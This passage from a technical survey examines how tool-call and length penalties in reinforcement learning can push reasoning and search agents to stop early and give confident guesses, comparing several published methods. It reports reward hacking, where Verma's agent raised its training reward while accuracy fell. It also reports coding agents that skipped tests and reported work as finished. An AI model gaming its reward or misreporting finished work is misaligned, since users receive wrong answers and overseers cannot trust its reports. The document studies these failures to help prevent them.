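A fixed penalty per search doesn't have to make an agent stop too early. An agent that knew how much each search would help could run the useful ones and skip the rest. Suppose a right answer earns 1, each search deducts 0.25, and a search raises the chance of a right answer by 5 percentage points on 70 questions out of a hundred and by 60 points on the other 30. The agent should search only on those 30. If it can't tell the questions apart, the average gain from a search is 0.215, which is less than the penalty. It then does best by never searching, and gives up an average of 18 right answers on those 30 questions.

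Training makes the problem harder because it changes which searches are useful. In the SAAS experiments, the share of questions the agent could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300. GRPO's rescaling of small penalties could make the problem worse.

SAAS therefore estimates during training which questions need a search. The agent attempts each question several times with search disabled and several times with it enabled. If enough attempts succeed without searching, the reward penalizes every search. If only the attempts with search succeed, the reward penalizes only searches beyond the smallest number that produced a correct answer. In unclear cases, it penalizes none. The penalties apply only to fully correct answers, and they start only after accuracy has stopped improving under a reward for correctness alone.

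A 7B model trained with SAAS averaged 48.7% accuracy on seven question sets with 0.97 searches per question. Search-R1, which does not penalize searches, averaged 42.9% with 1.25 searches, and HiPRAG, which judges each search separately, averaged 49.8% with 2.19. The gap between SAAS and HiPRAG was much larger on Natural Questions, where SAAS scored 47.8% and HiPRAG 56.0%, so some of the searches that SAAS removed may have been useful.

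In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the same objection to uniform penalties and propose a method called EAPO. In each group of 16 attempts, at least two must be made without tools. The maximum penalty for extra calls increases with the number of attempts that succeed. A right answer can lose at most 12.5% of its reward if only two of the 16 attempts are right, but up to 87.5% if 14 are right.

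On four sets of multi-step questions, a 7B model trained with EAPO reached 41.2% exact-match accuracy with an average of 2.08 calls, compared with 35.5% and 2.87 calls under GRPO. On mathematics, it gained about three points but used slightly more calls. The main comparisons don't test the objection, because they don't include a uniform penalty on calls and EAPO also changes how much each token counts in training. The fixed-penalty run in SAAS is more direct evidence.

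### A search agent with five rewards

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) is a practitioner's account of training language models on one or a few graphics processors. Verma's reward for a search agent was the sum of five terms. The main one was F1, which measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer from 0 to 1. A grounding term rewarded answers whose words appeared in the retrieved text. The other three penalized tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. Each term counted whether or not the answer was right.

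The agent improved early in training, and its held-out accuracy averaged about 26.8% at step 500. By step 1,000 the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. About 88% of the agent's answers counted as grounded.

The book's own record shows only about one search per question at step 1,000, which doesn't fit Verma's explanation that the agent had learned to look busy, with many searches and plausible citations. A simpler explanation is that one search was enough to find some text to copy, and the penalties discouraged a second. Stopping there would hurt accuracy on questions that need two facts from different places. In a separate run, Verma had raised the limit on the agent's turns to four, and accuracy on multi-step questions rose by about 15 points.

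The later collapse took a different form, with the agent's outputs growing so long at step 1,302 that they exceeded the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, but the collapse recurred by step 1,416.

The fix was to multiply the four other terms by F1 × σ(F1), where σ is the sigmoid described earlier. The multiplier is 0 for a completely wrong answer and about 0.73 for a fully correct one. This turns the charge for searches into a correct-only cost, and Verma reports that the agent stopped gaining reward at the expense of accuracy. Because the multiplier applies to all four terms, we can't tell from this change how much of the problem came from charging for searches. As with any correct-only cost, a large enough charge could still give guessing a higher reward than searching.

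A smooth multiplier gives some credit to answers that are nearly right. Verma prefers one partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this type of training doesn't need a differentiable reward, since it uses only the score of each attempt.

### A penalty with nothing to earn

If the reward contains only penalties, the best policy is to do nothing, which Li and Shi call the inaction trap. In a controlled comparison, they trained agents with a penalty for bad actions and no reward for finishing the task. Success fell to zero with every random seed, while the versions without a penalty kept making progress. The size of the effect varied a lot on larger models, so they report only which runs survived.

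Most developers reward success, but when every attempt in a group fails, only the penalties affect training. An agent that fails most of its tasks early in training could therefore learn to stop early with confident wrong answers, even though its reward includes a term for success.

Penalties don't always make agents passive. Li and Shi's full method penalizes specific harmful actions, such as deleting files recklessly, and gives credit for the proper alternative. On TerminalBench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands into a computer, harmful actions fell from 3.71 per task to 0.66. Productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13, and the success rate stayed near 10%. A penalty on every call is much riskier because the agent can avoid it by making no calls. Li and Shi advise against penalizing unproductive steps for the same reason.

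### Coding agents that stop early

The coding agents that Fu describes skipped tests that could have exposed a bug and reported the work as finished. This looks like early stopping with confident wrong answers. A penalty for effort could have caused it, but so could reward-seeking.

An agent can also do very little because it has never learned that more would help. Li and Shi trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to repair real software, a task far beyond its ability, with a reward only for success. It took about 1.5 productive actions per task from start to finish, although its reward had no charge for effort. When they added credit for running tests and editing files, and penalties for repeating failed commands and for editing without testing, productive actions rose to 6.5 in one run and 11.4 in another. (Some of that increase was certain, since the credit paid for those very actions, and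 the agent still solved almost nothing.)

It isn't known whether a cost term in the reward causes deployed coding agents to stop early with confident wrong answers. Developers seldom publish the rewards they use, so outsiders can't tell whether those rewards included a penalty for tokens, time or tool calls. Testing the explanation would require training the same model with and without the penalty, then counting how often each version claimed success after skipping a test that its work would have failed.

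## Setting the cost so that a guess does not win

A fixed penalty per search hurt accuracy because some questions need more work than others, and a fixed penalty per token has the same weakness. Developers can instead vary the penalty with difficulty, delay it until the policy is accurate, adjust it automatically to meet a target, or replace it with a limit. Each option removes only part of the incentive to guess.

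### Scaling the price by difficulty

Xiang, Blagden and colleagues (2025), in *Just Enough Thinking*, propose Adaptive Length Penalties (ALP), which lower the price of tokens on questions the policy often gets wrong. The policy attempts each question K times. If p is the share of right answers, an attempt of N tokens earns

R = correct − β · N · max(p, 1/K),

where "correct" is 1 or 0 and β sets the overall price level. A question the policy always solves has the full price, and one it solves a tenth of the time has a tenth of that price. The floor of 1/K keeps a small charge on questions it never solves. Wrong answers incur the charge too.

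(The abstract describes the penalty as inversely related to the pass rate, but in the formula it rises with the pass rate. The paper also defines N as a constant in one place. That can't be right, because a constant would lower every reward for a question equally and have no effect under GRPO.)

On the slow-starting question, a policy that works for four thousand tokens is right 60% of the time, so its penalty per thousand tokens is 0.6β. If β is above about 0.167, that penalty exceeds the break-even level of 0.10, and guessing has the higher expected reward. But a policy that always guesses is right only 20% of the time, which lowers the penalty to 0.2β. Working then has the higher expected reward unless β is above 0.5.

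Between those two values, neither always guessing nor always making a full attempt is stable. Training should push the policy towards a mixture of the two that brings the penalty to exactly 0.10. At β = 0.25, this happens at a pass rate of 40%, when half the answers are guesses. Accuracy therefore falls gradually as β rises, whereas with a fixed penalty it would drop suddenly from 60% to 20%. Developers have more chance of noticing the problem, but users still get many guesses.

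The table adds the two questions used earlier to compare costs. Work again means four thousand tokens.

| Question | Chance of being right: guess, work | Additive break-even price | β above which a working policy gains by guessing | β above which a guessing policy has no reason to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2%, 10% | 0.02 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Slow-starting | 20%, 60% | 0.10 | 0.167 | 0.50 |
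| Easier | 50%, 90% | 0.10 | 0.111 | 0.20 |

The figures omit the floor of 1/K. With groups of 16, including it lowers the hard question's last two entries to about 0.18 and 0.31. Without the floor, the fourth column equals the break-even penalty weight when only correct answers are penalized, because both designs subtract the same average amount from the reward of a policy that works through the question. ALP also gives a guessing policy an incentive to start working through questions again.

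In the main experiment, Xiang and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small mathematics model, for 100 steps. On MATH-500, its average answer shrank from 2,326 tokens to 646, and its accuracy fell from 81% to 80%. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, answer length fell from 3,906 tokens to 2,254, and accuracy rose from 22% to 24%.

The AIME comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the test cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. The starting model's answers averaged close to that length, so most of them were probably unfinished. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 38.75% for the same starting model on AIME 2024 alone. ALP also reduced words that signal checking, such as "verify", by two thirds while halving the length of answers, so the model dropped checks faster than other text.

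The penalty also seems unlikely to explain the shortening. If N counts tokens, β in the main run amounts to a penalty of at most 0.0001 per thousand tokens, a thousandth of the break-even penalty on the slow-starting question. On a second model, a β ten times smaller still shortened MATH-500 answers by 62%, compared with 76% at the usual setting. Either GRPO's rescaling or the length limit during training would produce this pattern. A run with β at zero would help separate these two explanations, but the paper doesn't report one.

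Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ExpThink* that, in general, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels difficulty adjustments in the reward. As with any small penalty, the effect is strongest when every attempt fails, so ALP gives no protection on the questions where it is most needed.

Bian and colleagues divide by the number of right answers in the group instead. Compared with standard GRPO, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.4% to 82.2% and cut tokens from 1,870 to 1,417, but it lowered accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems from 35.4% to 28.8%.

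A simpler fix is to remove the length term from hard questions. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) applies it only to right answers, and only on questions whose pass rate reaches a threshold. Groups with no right answer therefore create no pressure to shorten. Answers became much shorter with little loss of accuracy, although the researchers selected the shortest version of the model that lost no more than one point on a validation set.

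### Charging only after accuracy is secure

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Shorten After You're Right*, first tried the Kimi length reward from the start of training on logic puzzles. Responses quickly became very short and accuracy became unstable. They then designed a "lazy" penalty that applies under three conditions:

- The answer is right.
- It is longer than the shortest right answer in its group by more than a set margin, which was 200 tokens for the puzzles.
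- Accuracy on the current training batch is within five percentage points of its highest value so far.

When batch accuracy is high enough, a right answer within the margin receives a bonus of 0.5. A longer right answer receives its Kimi score, calculated from the lengths of the right answers only. If batch accuracy falls too far, the length term is zero for every answer until accuracy recovers.

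Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on puzzles involving two to eight people.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 79% | 2,632 |
| Kimi rule, added in a later stage | 82% | 763 |
| Arora and Zanette's reward | 68% | 843 |
| Lazy penalty | 93% | 535 |

The gains were smaller in three mathematics set-ups. Answers were 20–45% shorter than with a reward for correctness alone, and average accuracy changed by −0.1 to +1.7 points.

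Removing the margin gave the shortest answers but lowered accuracy. Accuracy also fell when the researchers loosened the third condition so much that the penalty was always on. Delaying the penalty therefore seems to help beyond the benefit of exempting wrong answers from it, although Lee and colleagues still don't know why correct-only rewards resist collapse.

The lazy penalty's weakness is that its switch depends on average accuracy. If hard questions make up a tenth of a batch and the policy's accuracy on them falls from 40% to zero, the batch average drops by only four percentage points. That is within the tolerance, so the penalty stays on even though the policy no longer answers any of those questions correctly. A separate switch for each difficulty level would detect the drop.

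Related methods use other signals. *AALC* (2025) phases in the length reward as validation accuracy approaches a target. Zhu and Li describe ASRR, which applies a length reward only once the policy reaches a target accuracy. ACOER instead weakens its length bonus when accuracy falls.

*ExpThink* reduces the reward for a long right answer only after the policy has solved the same question more briefly. For each question, it records the shortest right answer the policy has given so far. A right answer no more than 10% longer than that record earns 1, a longer right answer earns a reduced reward r, and a wrong answer earns 0.

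A lucky guess can also set the record, which never rises. Working on the slow-starting question then has an average reward of 0.60r, while guessing has an average reward of 0.20, so guessing is better when r is below one third. The default of r = 0.5 is safe only if working at least doubles the chance of a right answer. On a multiple-choice question where working raises that chance from 25% to 45%, one lucky guess would make guessing the better choice.

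### Adjusting the price to meet a target

Developers who know how many tokens they can afford may not know which price will produce that length. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) points out that the right price depends on how much redundant text the model currently writes, which changes during training. Constrained optimisation lets developers choose the outcome and have the training procedure find the price. They can set either of two targets:

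- Maximise accuracy, subject to average length ≤ B, a token budget.
- Minimise length, subject to average accuracy ≥ C, an accuracy floor.

*LACONIC* uses the token budget. After each batch, the trainer updates the price λ by

λ ← λ + η(average length / B − 1),

and keeps it between zero and a ceiling. The step size η controls how fast the price moves. With η = 0.01 and a budget of 2,000 tokens, a batch averaging 3,000 tokens raises λ by 0.005. When answers average less than the budget, λ falls, and at zero the policy trains on correctness alone. *Leash* (2025) uses a similar method and reports about 60% fewer tokens with little or no loss of accuracy.

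*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) uses the accuracy floor. A multiplier μ now sets the weight on accuracy, and a standard update is

μ ← max(0, μ + η(C − accuracy)).

While accuracy is above the floor, μ stays small and the method shortens the length budget. If accuracy falls below the floor, μ rises.

When questions get harder, a token budget keeps the cost steady and lets accuracy fall, while an accuracy floor maintains accuracy and lets the cost rise. On the slow-starting question, a floor of 50% rules out a policy that always guesses, but a budget does not. However, if the policy can't reach the floor, μ keeps growing until the length term hardly matters, and answers may never get shorter.

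Both targets use averages, so both can lead the policy to guess on hard questions. Suppose half the questions are like the hard one in the first table, half are like the easier one, and the budget is 2,000 tokens on average. Working on every easier question and guessing on every hard one gives 46% accuracy, while spreading the same work evenly gives 38%. Guessing on the hard questions therefore maximises accuracy under the budget, and it is also how the policy reaches an average of 46% with the fewest tokens. Preventing this requires a separate accuracy floor for each difficulty level.

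Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with several budgets.

| Training | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens | MATH: accuracy, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 38.8%, 8,140 | 85.9%, 3,019 |
| Correctness only | 29.6%, 6,122 | 85.3%, 1,767 |
| Budget of 2,000 | 34.8%, 3,976 | 85.6%, 1,556 |
| Budget of 1,500 | 29.6%, 3,458 | 84.4%, 1,353 |
| Budget of 1,000 | 28.1%, 2,665 | 83.8%, 1,049 |

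Cutting the budget from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by 6.7 points on AIME but only 1.9 on MATH. The budget can't explain all of the loss on AIME, because training for correctness alone lowered accuracy there too. Training limited answers to about 4,000 tokens, half the starting model's average on AIME.

*LACONIC* also changes how it charges each answer. Charging for every token made responses collapse early in training. The final method charges only for the part of an answer that exceeds the budget:

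R = correct − λ · max((length − B) / B, 0).

Tokens within the budget carry no penalty, so if four thousand tokens of work fit within it, guessing never earns a higher reward than working on the slow-starting question. The run that penalized every token later recovered. Once its answers had become too short, the update would have lowered the penalty, which couldn't happen with a fixed one. The run's final model averaged 47.4% across four tests with 3,281 tokens, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for the final method.

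The ceiling on λ is meant to ensure that any right answer, however long, earns more than a short wrong one, but it doesn't ensure that working through a question earns more on average than guessing. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the suggested ceiling is 1. On the slow-starting question, a full attempt earns 0.60 − λ on average, so guessing is better whenever λ is above 0.40, which the ceiling allows.

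### Limits instead of prices

The simplest way to control length without penalizing each token is to give zero reward to any answer that runs past a fixed limit. Tokens within the limit don't reduce the reward, so a policy that can finish its work in time gains no reward by stopping early to guess.

The incentive changes just before the token limit. Suppose a policy has used 3,900 of its 4,000 tokens and has no answer. If it works past the limit, it earns zero, while an answer with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.10 on average. Training therefore favours a guess, and the reward is the same whether or not the answer includes a warning. Guessing at a deadline can be reasonable, but the policy needs a calibration reward or an option to abstain to learn to signal that it is uncertain.

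Tan and colleagues give answers that overrun a score of −1. This strengthens the incentive to guess, because even an answer that is certain to be wrong scores one point more if it stays within the limit.

A limit can also make an immediate guess attractive when the policy can't predict how long its work will take. Suppose 60% of finished attempts at the slow-starting question are right. If an unfinished attempt earns zero, guessing is better when fewer than a third of attempts finish in time. If it earns −1, guessing is better when fewer than three quarters do.

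Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, argue that such limits owe much of their bad reputation to poor training methods. They trained a seven-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with a limit of 4,000 tokens. At the start, all 16 attempts earned zero on nearly half the questions, mainly because they exceeded the limit. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling under standard GRPO. When they divided advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps and was around three points higher at a similar length.

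The full method also filters out every group in which all attempts earned the same reward and allows larger increases in the probability of rare words. It shortened answers by more than 70%, and the model regained its lost accuracy. Without the filter, average length levelled off at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this to easy questions dominating each batch.

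Filtering prevents the policy from learning to shorten failed attempts, but it also removes every question the policy can't yet solve within the limit. Those questions may return to training as the policy learns to work more concisely, but it never learns from any that can't be solved within 4,000 tokens by any method. A variant of DLER allows more tokens on hard questions and fewer on easy ones, which shortened answers on this model by a further 11%.

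Developers can also limit errors instead of tokens. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) does this for a finished model by tracking the model's confidence in its current answer. The system stops the model when that confidence passes an upper threshold. It also stops the model when confidence stays below a curve that rises with the number of tokens used, and then treats the question as unsolvable and passes it to an expert instead of giving the user a confident guess.

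The upper threshold comes from a set of questions with known answers:

1. For each candidate threshold, measure how often the system would have stopped with a wrong answer.
2. Add a margin for error, which is larger when there are fewer questions.
3. Discard every threshold whose total exceeds the error limit chosen by the user.
4. From the rest, use the one that wastes the least reasoning after the model first reaches a right answer.

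A similar procedure sets the lower curve, where the error is stopping on a question when the model would have had the right answer at many of its later steps.

The limit on wrong answers applies to all questions, not just those on which the system stops early because of high confidence. Suppose the upper threshold stops the system on 20% of questions and 25% of those answers are wrong. The error rate across all questions is then 5%, so the system meets a 5% limit. Developers who care about false certainty should also measure the error rate among the confident early answers.

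The guarantee depends on new questions resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Dong, Qin and Shah (*When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, 2026) limited a different error, the share of all questions that full reasoning gets right but early stopping gets wrong. When they applied a stopping rule to a task it wasn't calibrated for, this error exceeded the limit in 18 of 44 cases. Recalibrating on the new task restored control of the error.

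A limit on average error can also hide lost accuracy on hard questions. If a tenth of the questions are hard, a 5% limit allows early stopping to cause wrong answers on half of them.

### Checks for the designer

Before training, developers can calculate the reward that a policy that always guesses would receive at each difficulty level. They make the starting model answer immediately, score those answers with the full reward, and compare that score with the score for its normal attempts. The table shows this comparison for the three example questions, with an additive penalty of 0.05 per thousand tokens.

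| Question | Average reward for guessing | Average reward for working |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| Slow-starting | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Easier | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| All three, equally common | 0.24 | 0.33 |

Working through the questions looks better overall, but guessing is better on the hard one. Developers who use GRPO should repeat the comparison using advantages instead of rewards, since rescaling can favour guessing even when the rewards favour working.

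Testing several penalties can then show where accuracy starts to fall quickly. Bian and colleagues varied r, the reward for a long correct answer, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. A lower r penalizes length more heavily.

| r | MATH-500: accuracy, tokens | AIME 2024: accuracy, tokens | Accuracy points per thousand tokens, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 84.8%, 2,343 | 35.8%, 7,557 | 14.7 |
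| 0.5 | 82.2%, 1,417 | 28.8%, 5,350 | 23.3 |
| 0.3 | 70.4%, 651 | 16.9%, 2,781 | 43.1 |
| 0 | 43.6%, 314 | 7.9%, 1,510 | 61.4 |

On MATH-500, accuracy fell by less than three points when the setting was lowered from 0.7 to 0.5, then by nearly 12 when it was lowered from 0.5 to 0.3. At zero, a long right answer earned no more than a wrong one, and the model gave very short, mostly wrong answers. Yet that model had by far the best ratio of accuracy to length, so the ratio is a poor basis for choosing the length penalty.

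Training a separate policy at each cost penalty, as Nohara and colleagues did, helps separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of longer training. Several runs per penalty are better still, because identical settings can produce different results. Some runs should start from a model that already gives short answers. If its answers stay short at a penalty where models in other runs keep working on the problem, lowering the penalty after a collapse won't be enough to repair it.

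During training, developers should track accuracy and calibration separately for each difficulty level. The levels should be set from the starting model's pass rates and kept fixed. Xiang and colleagues instead sorted questions by each trained model's own pass rate. This is useful for studying how a model allocates its tokens, but it can mislead when used to detect early stopping, because a question the model now gets wrong by stopping early will look like one that was always hard.

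Calibration should also be measured separately for easy and hard questions. If a model's stated confidence is 50% on every answer, and it gets 90% of easy questions and 10% of equally common hard ones right, its average confidence matches its overall accuracy even though it is overconfident by 40 percentage points on the hard questions.

The most direct test for early stopping is to make the policy continue after it has stopped. Developers take a random sample of early answers, both right and wrong, require a fixed amount of further work on each, and compare the new answers with the old ones. Suppose that in a sample of 100, spending 4,000 more tokens per answer corrects 30 wrong answers and makes five right ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 25 percentage points, or about 6 points per thousand tokens. If users value that gain more than the extra cost and waiting time, the policy is stopping too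 soon.

No improvement is harder to interpret. The policy may have finished all the useful work, or training may have left it unable to use more time. Giving the same partial attempts to the starting model can help distinguish these cases. If the starting model corrects many of the answers and the trained policy doesn't, useful work remained and training has removed some of the policy's ability to do it.
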